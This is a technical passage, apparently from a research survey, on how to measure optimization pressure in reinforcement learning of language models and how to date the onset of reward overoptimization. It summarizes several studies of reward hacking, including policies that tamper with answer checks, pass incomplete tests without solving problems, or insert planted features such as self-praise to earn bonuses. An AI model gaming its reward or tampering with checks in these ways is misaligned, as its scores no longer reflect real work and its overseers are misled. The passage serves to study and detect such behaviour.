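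Reducing the batch size 256-fold, from 256 parallel copies of each game to one, changed the average final return by only 0.052 on a normalized scale. Most of that difference came from an unexplained gap in one game, Heist. Without Heist, the difference was 0.019.

This is good evidence that the full set of corrections works, but weaker evidence that the proximal policy's age matters much. The gap grew by 0.709 when the team left out the learning-rate correction, but by only 0.041 when they left out just the age correction, a small but statistically significant increase. They note that PPG isn't very sensitive to the strength of its KL penalty. The staleness experiment is more convincing evidence that age matters, because changing the proximal policy clearly changed how well PPO learned.

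Language-model researchers now use the decoupled objective when generation and training overlap. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains a model to teach, uses it through AReaL, an open system for asynchronous training. AReaL can also update the weights partway through a response. As *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, one response can then contain tokens from several versions of the policy, so tokens in the same episode can differ in age.

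### Penalties toward a recent policy and toward the initial policy

"KL penalty" can refer to two things. The first is a penalty for moving away from a recent policy, which limits how far each update moves the policy. Schulman and colleagues describe an adaptive version that doubles the penalty coefficient when an update moves the policy more than 1.5 times the target KL and halves it when the movement is less than the target divided by 1.5. The recent policy used as the reference changes as training proceeds, so enough updates can still take the policy far from where it began.

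A KL penalty toward the initial policy limits the policy's total distance from its starting point. Because the initial policy stays fixed, the pull back toward it grows as the policy moves away, until it balances the reward. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, if A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, then with a penalty of 0.455 per nat the best policy chooses A 90% of the time, which is 0.37 nats from the start. Once the policy gets there, another thousand steps would not move it any further.

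Gao and colleagues tested several strengths of this second penalty, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL distance, gold reward was the same whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, so it affected gold reward much as stopping the run early would. They caution that some evidence suggested this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

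If the result holds, KL can convert steps between penalized and unpenalized runs. Suppose an unpenalized run reaches 9 nats at step 200 and 36 nats at step 400, while a penalized run has leveled off at 9 nats by step 400. The penalized run's gold reward at step 400 should then match the unpenalized run's at step 200. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL without raising gold reward, so the penalized run's proxy reward would be higher. Matching the runs by proxy reward would therefore give the wrong step.

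Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's built-in limit on how fast the policy changes, which also slows KL growth, seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, and they didn't know why. So two runs at the same KL may not be equivalent if different mechanisms slowed their KL growth. Some recent recipes, including the baseline that Khatri and colleagues started from, avoid part of the problem by dropping the KL penalty against the initial policy.

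### Several passes over the same data

An *epoch* is one pass through a dataset, which in reinforcement learning can be a batch of finished episodes or the full list of prompts. In PPO, it usually means another pass over the same responses. For a whole run, it often means going through the prompts again and generating new responses. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, one pass through the prompts takes about 1,000 steps, and longer runs make more passes.

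The table shows what each kind of second pass adds to the run in the earlier example, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 400 steps with 512 episodes per step.

| Version of the run | Optimizer steps | Episodes generated | FLOPs (× 10¹⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 400 | 204,800 | 9.8 |
| Second pass over each batch of responses | 800 | 204,800 | 17.2 |
| Second pass over the prompts, with new responses | 800 | 409,600 | 19.7 |

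Training again on the same responses avoids generating new ones, so it adds 75% to the compute instead of 100%. It doubles the steps without adding any episodes, so neither count reliably measures optimization pressure. The second pass changes the policy, so the episode count understates the optimization. But the pass adds no new information about the reward, and more of its tokens have reached the clip limit, so the step count probably overstates it. Hilton and colleagues regard extra passes as essentially redundant when batches are very small, apart from an effect similar to changing the learning rate. Their batch-size method therefore requires a single pass.

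In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied clipping, measured the trade-off between using more examples and training for more epochs. They used PPO to train 1-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. The published settings put each batch of 1,024 prompts into a single minibatch, which suggests that an epoch was a pass over the prompts with new responses. They measured total training in example-epochs, the number of examples times the number of epochs.

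With 100,000 examples, accuracy peaked at around 8 to 16 epochs and then leveled off. The chance that at least one of 16 responses was correct fell substantially after 4 epochs, even as the share of correct responses kept rising. The team concluded that training was mostly making the model more confident in answers it could already find. When the total number of examples processed, counting repeats, was the same, more passes over a moderate dataset typically worked better than fewer passes over a larger one.

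Two of the longest runs had similar step counts, but a difference in the data apparently led them to very different policies. One made 32 passes over 100,000 examples and the other made 8 passes over 400,000, so both had 3.2 million example-epochs, or about 3,125 batches. The run with more examples learned to write responses that overran the model's context window, and its performance dropped sharply, while the run with more passes didn't have this problem. One pair of small models can't establish that repetition is generally safer, especially with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

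### What to log

| Quantity | Sign that it has distorted the step count |
|---|---|
| Clipped fraction, at each step on a batch | It rises over the steps on one batch, or differs between runs |
| KL per step, and KL from the initial policy | KL per step falls at a constant learning rate, or total KL levels off while training continues |
| Age of the data and of the proximal policy, in optimizer steps | Either age changes during a run or differs between runs |
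| Passes over each batch, and over the prompts | Later passes over a batch add much less KL than the first |

Hilton and colleagues suggest rough thresholds for the clipped fraction. If it is well below 1%, the clipping limit is probably too loose to have much effect. If it is well above 10% with one pass over the data, or 20% with several, the learning rate is often too high. Their advice is based on video games, so a language-model team should first check how many tokens its software clips when the policy hasn't changed.

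Data age should cover the whole delay between generating a token and training on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this delay into updates made while a response is still being written and updates made while it waits in a queue. Long responses are likely to accumulate more of the first kind, so the average age can rise during a run just because responses get longer. Systems that change weights mid-response need to log an age for each token.

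KL per step is the most direct check on whether steps are the same size, but the total KL also depends on whether the steps point in the same direction. If each of 100 steps moves the policy by 0.0001 nats, the total is about 1 nat when the steps all point the same way and about 0.01 nats when their directions are random. A log therefore needs both the KL of each step and the KL from the initial policy.

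## Dating the onset of overoptimization

The *onset* is the amount of optimization pressure at which overoptimization or reward hacking begins. To say that one run overoptimized sooner than another, a team needs to locate the onset in each. Researchers use several rules to do this, and their results can differ by more than a hundred steps on the same run.

### Three rules on one curve

Researchers can define onset as the step where the gold reward peaks, the first step where the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward by a set amount, or the first step where a set share of episodes exploit a flaw in the reward. The table shows a hypothetical run that a team tests every 50 steps.

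| Step | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap | Hacking episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 3% |
| 150 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 250 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 48% |
| 350 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 62% |

Gold reward peaks at step 150. The gap first reaches 0.20 at step 200, and hacking first reaches 25% at step 250 and 50% at step 350. A gap threshold of 0.10 puts onset at step 100, while the policy is still improving. Two papers could therefore report onsets at steps 150 and 350 for identical runs, if one uses the peak in gold reward and the other uses 50% hacking.

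In real runs, the onset date also depends on the rule used. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests and used the complete set as the gold reward. The gold pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. Their rule dates onset to the first of two consecutive evaluations where at least 25% of programs do well on the incomplete tests and fail nearly all of the complete ones, which occurred near step 164. At step 180 the share was only about 40%, so a 50% threshold would have given a later date.

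### Finding the gold peak

The gold peak requires no threshold and matches the definition of overoptimization most closely. But a team can recognize a peak only after the gold reward has fallen, and measurement noise can easily shift it. If the gold reward in the table is a pass rate on 500 prompts, each value has a standard error of about 0.02. With independent errors, step 200 would score higher than step 150 more than a third of the time. Fitting a smooth curve to all the points reduces the effect of noise if the curve has the right shape.

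Dating the onset also requires testing from early in the run. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, in a run of 476 steps. The differences between neighboring checkpoints are within the noise, but the overall fall is probably real. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 percentage points on a larger set of questions. Accuracy could have peaked at step 15 or at any earlier step, including step 0.

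In some runs, the gold score has no peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work on selection methods such as best-of-n in which true reward could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. If it rises throughout, the highest gold score is the last one measured, and it would be a mistake to report that step as the onset of overoptimization.

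A run's final score also does not show when the run peaked or how high. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with a language model judging which of two responses was better. A larger judge served as the gold evaluator and compared checkpoints in pairs, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. One policy, whose judge had been specially trained, peaked at a gold rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. Another, whose judge had no special training, never got as high but finished at 542. Which judge looks better therefore depends on whether the policies are compared at step 460 or at their peaks. The team tested every 10 steps and also averaged each run's five best ratings, which makes the comparison less dependent on one lucky result.

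### Thresholds for the gap and for hacking

A gap threshold lets a team date onset while a run is in progress, but the size of the gap depends partly on how generous each judge is. In the medical-rubric run described earlier, the gap between the cheap and strong judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. A 25-point threshold would have been useless there because the gap was already larger than that before it widened. Yang and colleagues therefore do not interpret the gap's size and look only at whether the two curves diverge. Subtracting the gap at step 0 would remove a constant bias, but not one that changes as the policy's responses change.

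*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) uses two signals to date onset. A 4-billion-parameter policy received a clean judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a planted feature, such as praise for itself. Onset is the first step where the average gap between the total reward and the clean score passes one threshold and the share of top-scoring responses containing the planted feature passes another. Both signals are smoothed over five steps.

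To avoid relying on one arbitrary choice, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gap thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12 and share thresholds from 15% to 30%. They report the most common date and the range.

| Training data | Planted feature | Onset step | Range over 12 threshold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |
| Instruction following | Set format | 301 | 301–443 |
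| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Medical questions | Tone | 68 | 68–79 |

The medical run that rewarded particular words has a sharp onset, so any reasonable threshold gives nearly the same step. In the format run, the shortcut's share took about 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30%, so the onset date depends heavily on the threshold. Two other combinations of data and feature produced no hacking during the run. The ranges reflect only the choice of threshold, and repeating a run with another random seed could shift its onset date by more than these ranges.

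The two signals overlap more than they seem to. The two rewards differ only by the bonus, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of responses earned it. Both thresholds therefore track the spread of the planted feature, and neither requires the clean score to fall. The rule dates when a shortcut spreads, which may be before or after the gold peak.

A reference onset date can at least be used to test other methods. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs without access to the clean scores or the bonus. Its best version placed onset within 16 steps of the reference in five runs. In the format run, it placed onset 82 steps late, which was still inside that run's range.

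### A signal that comes before hacking

Beigi and colleagues, also in June 2026, looked for a change in the policy that precedes visible hacking. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked it whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what explained any difference. Two other language models graded the answers. Their precursor score is the share of programs for which the policy got high grades on all three questions.

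The score crossed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached 25%. The 0.35 threshold is descriptive, though the score's rise also came first at nearby thresholds. If onset is instead dated by the peak in gold reward, near step 100, the same signal came about 24 steps late. A claim that a measurement gives early warning is therefore hard to interpret unless it states how onset was dated.

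The precursor score still adds information beyond the current hacking rate. Checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5% but a high precursor score averaged a 37% hacking rate 20 steps later. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15–30% of the time but had low precursor scores averaged only 25% after the same interval.

In another experiment, the team copied the policy at step 180 and trained the copy on the gold reward for 80 steps. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the precursor score barely changed. When they restored the flawed reward, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas the initial policy had taken 164 steps to reach that level. The number of further steps a policy needs to reach onset therefore depends on its training history, even when its hacking rate is close to zero.

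### Unfinished runs and repeated seeds

A run can also stop just before onset. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model earned a hidden bonus for using an arbitrary word in a story. One word appeared in 0.31% of stories before training and in half of them by step 45. Another word, which started at 0.16%, had reached 47.7% when its run ended at step 100. By a 50% rule the second run had no onset, but describing it as safe would be badly wrong, because the run shows only that onset comes after step 100.

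Statisticians call a run that ends before onset *censored*, and such runs can bias the average onset step. Suppose a team repeats a 200-step recipe with ten random seeds. Seven runs reach onset, at steps 80, 95, 105, 120, 130, 150 and 185, and three do not reach it by step 200. Dropping those three gives a mean of 124, which is too early because it leaves out the slowest runs. Entering them as 200 gives a mean of 147, which is only a lower bound. The median is 140 regardless of when the three runs would have reached onset. If fewer than half the runs had reached onset, the team could report only that the median lies beyond step 200.

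Onset steps in this example differ by more than a factor of two across seeds, so a single run would be weak evidence about the recipe. Random sampling determines which responses the policy tries, and an exploit found early can change the rest of the run. A recipe therefore has a distribution of onset steps. The median describes a typical run, but a team planning one expensive run may care more about the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset.

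### Predicting onset with SimHack

SimHack, which Deng and colleagues at Google Research released in October 2026, tries to predict that distribution before training begins. They collected 325 runs across 33 recipes, totaling more than 19 million episodes and about 9,000 GPU-hours of training. The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the tasks were programming problems with a known loophole. In some runs the policy could interfere with how its answer was checked, and in others it could satisfy a few visible examples without solving the problem.

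Each episode is classified as correct, hacking or other, and the 50% rule determines onset. In the first kind of environment, an episode that solves the problem but also tampers with the check counts as hacking. Onset can therefore occur before the share of working solutions falls.

The simulator doesn't model the policy's weights. It keeps the probabilities of the three outcomes for every prompt, starting from the policy's measured behavior before training. At each simulated step, it samples outcomes for the prompts in the batch and uses them to update the probabilities for all prompts, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

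$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta_t A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t.$$

For one prompt and one outcome (correct or hacking), Δ is how much training has changed the log-odds of that outcome relative to "other". The sampled outcomes determine $b_t$, which adds new changes, and $A_t$, which strengthens or weakens existing ones. $\eta_t$ is the learning rate relative to that of the runs used for fitting.

Halving the learning rate therefore halves each simulated update. If $A_t$ were zero and $b_t$ constant, the total change would be proportional to the cumulative learning rate Λ, which is the scale that fitted the collapse experiments. In the simulator, $b_t$ depends on what the policy samples, so runs with the same Λ can reach onset at different times.

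For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of one recipe on the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then simulated 100 runs of each of eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model and compared the simulated runs with real ones. As a baseline, they split each recipe's ten real runs in half and used the median of one half to predict the median of the other.

| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack's error | Error using five real runs |
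|---|---|---|
| Random prompt order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random prompt order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most hackable prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most hackable prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 responses per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 responses per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

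The last column directly measures seed noise, because both halves used the same recipe. Even with five runs in each half, the medians differed by almost a quarter on average. A 20% difference in onset between two recipes with one run each is therefore no evidence that the recipes differ.

SimHack also ranked the recipes better than five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67, although eight recipes are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Part of its advantage is that its median comes from 100 simulated runs and adds little noise, while the baseline compares two noisy medians. Even a perfect prediction would differ from the median of five real runs, possibly by about as much as SimHack's did. For the 20th percentile, the two methods were nearly tied, with losses of 7.9% and 8.3% on a measure that penalizes late predictions four times as heavily as early ones.

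Both methods have zero error in the lower-learning-rate row, apparently because neither the real nor the simulated runs reach 50%. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for any such run, so the real and simulated onsets match. Without that row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The cumulative learning rate, Λ, also suggests that the run with the lower learning rate ended before onset. Its rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with the default of 7 × 10⁻⁵, and both runs used cosine decay. With schedules of equal length, the slower run ends with only 43% of the default run's Λ, which the default run passes after about 22% of its steps. If onset requires a fixed Λ and occurs after that point in the default run, the slower run would end before reaching it. SimHack correctly predicted a late onset for this recipe, but a run without an onset can't show whether the number of steps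 to onset scales exactly with the learning rate.

### What moved the onset

Learning rate, prompt order and responses per prompt were the settings that moved onset, and prompt order had a surprisingly large effect. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new prompt orderings, which in real training reached onset 96.6% later on average than four ordinary orderings. Reordering prompts changes none of the usual counts, such as training steps, so no correction for learning rate or batch size could have predicted the delay.

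Sampling more responses per prompt could bring onset forward when measured in steps, which Deng and colleagues attribute to more chances of discovering the exploit. But each step with 64 responses per prompt uses 1,024 episodes, while a step with 16 uses 256. The run with 64 responses therefore trains on more episodes before hacking takes over, unless it reaches onset in a quarter of the steps or fewer.

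The initial hacking rate did not reliably predict how soon a policy would reach 50% either, since some policies that hacked more before training took substantially longer to get there. Prime Intellect found a much closer relationship between starting rate and timing. Words that were common at the start generally spread sooner, but the comparison kept the model, task and training settings fixed. The starting rate therefore seems useful for predicting onset within one setup but unreliable across setups.

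### When more steps make no difference

Task difficulty can affect whether and when hacking occurs. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole, using ten seeds per setting. They counted a run as hacking once exploiting responses outnumbered correct ones. All ten runs on hard problems hacked within 400 steps, but only six of ten did on a set with easier problems, where onset came about 70 steps later on average.

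To check whether the other four runs just needed longer, Wong and colleagues doubled the length of all the easy-data runs to 800 steps. Neither hacking nor performance on the test problems changed significantly, so using step count as a measure of optimization pressure would have greatly overstated how much further those policies had been optimized. This result comes from one environment, and a learning rate that has decayed almost to zero can cause a similar plateau. Anyone repeating the check should report the cumulative learning rate for each half of the run.

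The difference between the two datasets is less certain than the plateau, since comparing six out of ten with ten out of ten gives a p-value of about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test. The rule also tends to date onset later on the easier set, which may account for part of the 70-step delay. The initial policy solved 49% of the easier problems and 20% of the hard ones, so exploits had to become more common on the easier set before they could outnumber correct answers.

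### Episodes as chances to find an exploit

Before training can reinforce an exploit, the policy has to produce it at least once. Each episode is a chance to do so. If every episode has the same small probability p of containing the exploit, then over N episodes

$$\text{expected finds} = Np, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Np}.$$

The 400-step run from earlier sections used 512 episodes per step, or 204,800 in total. An exploit that appears once in 100,000 episodes would appear about twice on average in such a run, and has an 87% chance of appearing at least once.

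| Steps | Episodes | Expected finds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51,200 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 200 | 102,400 | 1.02 | 64% |
| 400 | 204,800 | 2.05 | 87% |

The learning rate doesn't appear in this calculation. Doubling the batch size doubles the chances per step, so episodes are the natural unit for measuring discovery, even when another unit better measures how far the policy has moved.

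Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, suggested in April 2026 that this kind of comparison could show a run is unlikely to produce hacking, but they found exploit rates very hard to measure. At their first checkpoint, roughly 10,000 attempts contained two exploits, and an indirect estimate for rare events was too low by a factor of about 100,000.

Finding no exploit in a large sample before training is weak evidence that none will appear during training. Suppose a team samples 100,000 responses and sees no exploit. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000, and at that rate the exploit would almost certainly appear during the 400-step run. To show that the chance of it appearing is below 5%, the team would need about 12 million responses with no exploit, nearly 60 times as many as the run itself uses.

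The larger problem is that training changes p. EleutherAI measured exploit rates that rose from about 0.03% to 61% over one training process. No one could have calculated the final rate from the first. The process was supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, so the rate may rise more slowly under reinforcement learning. Four types of exploit didn't appear at the early checkpoints but appeared in 44% of attempts at the final one.

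In reinforcement learning, finding an exploit once can make the model use it more often, and the size of this effect depends on how hard the prompt is. Suppose one of 16 responses to a prompt earns full reward through an exploit and the other 15 earn nothing. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the exploit an advantage of about 3.9, so the update strongly favors it. If the other 15 responses are correct and also earn full reward, the exploit's advantage is zero and the update does not reinforce it.

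The rate can also change before the run first finds the exploit, as training changes related behavior. If a rate of 1 in 100,000 halves every 50 steps, the 400-step run has a 31% chance of finding the exploit. If the rate doubles every 50 steps, the expected number of finds is about 94, so at least one is almost certain. The fixed-rate answer of 87% lies between these cases, and which case is closer to the actual run can't be determined from the initial policy alone.

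The step at which a policy first finds an exploit also doesn't date the onset of overoptimization. Prime Intellect's rarest word appeared about once in 640 responses before training, and each step used 128 responses, so the policy should have first produced it after about five steps. The word took more than 100 steps to reach half of all responses. Most of those steps evidently went into reinforcing the exploit after the policy had found it, and that stage depends on learning rate, prompts and competing rewards as well as on the number of episodes.

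## Comparing policies of different sizes

Training a large policy is expensive, so teams often try a recipe on a smaller one first. If gold reward peaks at step 200 in the small run, it may peak at a different step in the large one, because policies of different sizes differ in compute per step, response to the learning rate and starting point.

A policy with 6 billion parameters uses five times as many FLOPs per step as one with 1.2 billion, if both train on the same number of tokens.

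Larger models usually need lower learning rates. Each unit adds up many weighted inputs, and Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the network. If those changes push the sum in the same direction, a unit with twice as many inputs shifts twice as far. At equal depth, a policy with five times the parameters is about 2.2 times as wide, so by this argument the same cumulative learning rate would move its outputs further. This is only a rough guide, since Song and colleagues' Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters collapsed at the same cumulative learning rate, although the larger one is wider.

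A larger policy also tends to start with a higher gold reward, so it has less to gain from training. Its gold reward may therefore rise less before peaking, even if it overoptimizes just as much as a smaller policy.

### Two policies and one reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL in both runs, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly equal, although they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less before its peak. Its KL was also lower after the same number of steps. Repeating the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

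These findings mean that the choice of unit determines which policy appears more resistant to overoptimization. Suppose gold reward peaks at 25 nats for both policies, which the smaller policy reaches in 300 steps and the larger in 400. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Gao and colleagues found.

| Unit | Smaller policy's peak | Larger policy's peak | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
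| Steps | 300 | 400 | Larger policy lasts 1.3 times as long |
| FLOPs, in steps of the smaller policy | 300 | 2,000 | Larger policy lasts 6.7 times as long |
| KL divergence | 25 nats | 25 nats | No difference |

One run can have had more optimization than another when measured in steps or compute, but less when measured in KL. Suppose a team stops the smaller policy at step 300 and the larger one at step 350. The larger policy has taken more steps and used nearly six times the compute. But if d, the square root of KL, grows in proportion to steps, the larger policy has reached only 19 nats and its gold reward is still rising. The smaller policy's gold reward is already at its peak.

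With matched FLOPs, the larger policy would train for only 60 steps to the smaller one's 300 and would reach about 0.6 nats. Its lack of overoptimization at that point would be very weak evidence about the effect of policy size.

Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on viewing this kind of training as Bayesian inference. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

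The initial policy $\pi_0$ acts as a prior, and the reward r multiplies each response's probability by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the policy. One proposal is that a larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from before reinforcement learning. It would then start from a better prior without applying more optimization to the reward model.

A better prior could also lead to less movement. In the earlier two-response example, the penalized policy went from choosing A 50% of the time to 90%, which multiplied the odds of A by nine and gave a KL of 0.37 nats. With the same penalty and reward, a policy that starts at 70% goes to about 95%. Its KL is only 0.21 nats, and its average reward rises by 0.25 instead of 0.40. The 6-billion-parameter policy likewise gained less and moved less, but differences in learning rate or in how the two networks respond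 to an update could also explain its smaller KL.

The main weakness is that two sizes can't establish a trend. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and say a more careful study might find one. Their policies differ in size by a factor of five, so the comparison would miss a change that happens only in much larger models.

### Larger agents that exploit more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied size over a much wider range and got less reassuring results. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic response and blood-glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and varied the agents' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. For five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned a lower true reward. For four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly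 at some size, a drop they call a *phase transition*.

One traffic agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which briefly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway could keep moving quickly. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the ramp made no progress.

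In most of the environments, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward, even when Pan and colleagues measured the correlation on trained agents, so the correlation didn't make the proxy's flaws obvious. Larger networks weren't always worse. When a Riverraid agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally maneuvered better and scored more points, which was the true objective.

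Pan and colleagues count both model size and training steps as "optimization power", which they define as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. But in Riverraid, training for longer on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward, while larger networks did not show this decline on what appears to be the same proxy. An agent's size therefore can't simply be converted into an equivalent number of steps.

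These results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because Pan and colleagues plotted the rewards of trained agents against their size, while Gao and colleagues tracked two policies as KL increased. A larger agent could end with a lower true reward because it moved further along the same curve, or because its curve turned down sooner or more steeply. Without the true reward at matched KL or matched proxy reward, we can't tell which happened.

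The abrupt cases suggest another possibility, that the larger agent found a strategy the smaller one never learned. An experiment that only used agents below the size at which this happens might find no effect of size. The agents were also small control and game-playing networks, whereas pretrained language models can already produce a wide range of behavior before reinforcement learning starts. The results are good evidence that size can make exploitation worse, but not that it usually does so in language models.

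### Smaller policies that overoptimize sooner

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the opposite pattern. They studied methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model or newly sampled episodes. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of the KL constraint. They used GPT-4's judgments of the summaries in place of gold reward.

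The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the others under the same constraints and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO, which trains toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

At first sight, this contradicts the finding that policy size hardly affects the KL at which gold reward peaks. But direct preference methods change two things when the policy grows. They define an implicit reward,

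$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

so the policy is also its own reward model. A larger policy is therefore a larger proxy, and larger separate reward models also produced a gentler decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Rafailov and colleagues found evidence that the smaller proxies were worse. Response length alone explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. They suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features such as length.

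In both studies, the smaller policy moved further in KL under the same nominal setting, whether that was the number of PPO steps or the DPO constraint strength β. Using the same number of steps or the same β for every size therefore doesn't equalize optimization pressure.

A similar confound appears in ordinary reinforcement learning when a team changes its reward model along with its policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses proxy reward models of the same size as its policies, which range from 1 to 3 billion parameters. For the larger policies, it also replaces the 8-billion-parameter gold model with GPT-4.1 Nano. This is a sensible way to keep the gold model stronger than the proxy, but a difference between the small and large runs could come from the policy, the proxy or the gold model.

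### How much a policy learns per step

A larger policy may also learn more from each step, which would affect when it discovers and adopts an exploit. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured learning speed in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 512 at every size, and ran each configuration three times. They fitted the error rate L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong, with

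$$\ln L = -k(N)\ln D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

D is the amount of training data, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the overall level of error for a model of that size. The exponent k, called the *learning efficiency*, rises with model size toward the limit $K_{\max}$ and reaches half that limit when N equals $N_0$. The same form fitted the results when compute replaced D.

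With a fixed batch size, doubling the data doubles the steps, which multiplies the error by $2^{-k}$. The table uses one set of constants that Tan and colleagues fitted to the base models, with $K_{\max}$ = 0.135 and $N_0$ = 11.5 billion.

| Parameters | Learning efficiency k | Cut in error from doubling the steps | Increase in steps for a 10% cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.028 | 1.9% | 44 times |
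| 7 billion | 0.051 | 3.5% | 7.9 times |
| 14 billion | 0.074 | 5.0% | 4.1 times |
| 32 billion | 0.099 | 6.7% | 2.9 times |
| 72 billion | 0.116 | 7.8% | 2.5 times |

A training step doesn't produce the same amount of learning at every model size, as measured by the fractional reduction in error. Going from 100 to 200 steps cuts the 72-billion-parameter model's error by 7.8% and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 3.5%, a ratio of 2.2. The larger model's advantage is smaller in percentage points. At the models' final error rates of about 0.39 and 0.66, these cuts equal 3.0 and 2.3 points, a ratio of 1.3.

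Comparing models at equal compute gives yet another ranking. The 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one early on, because it could take 2.25 times as many steps with the same FLOPs. In the rest of the range, larger models did better than smaller ones, despite taking fewer steps.

The curves fitted well, with R² above 0.99, but the constants are less certain than that suggests. A second fitting method raised $N_0$ for the base models from 11.5 to 17.0 billion. Llama 3 models followed the same formula with a lower limit, about 0.09. The Qwen2.5 limit is also an extrapolation, since Tan and colleagues had no Qwen2.5 model larger than 72 billion parameters to test.

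The larger concern is that the formula may not apply to other tasks. It predicts that learning efficiency rises by a factor of 3.6 between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but Gao and colleagues compared policies of those sizes and concluded that the larger one did not learn faster. They used different models and rewarded general instruction following, where a small policy may already be able to produce most of what the reward model scores highly. A small policy may be unable to solve a hard mathematics problem however many times it tries. How much a policy of a given size learns from each step therefore seems to depend on the task.

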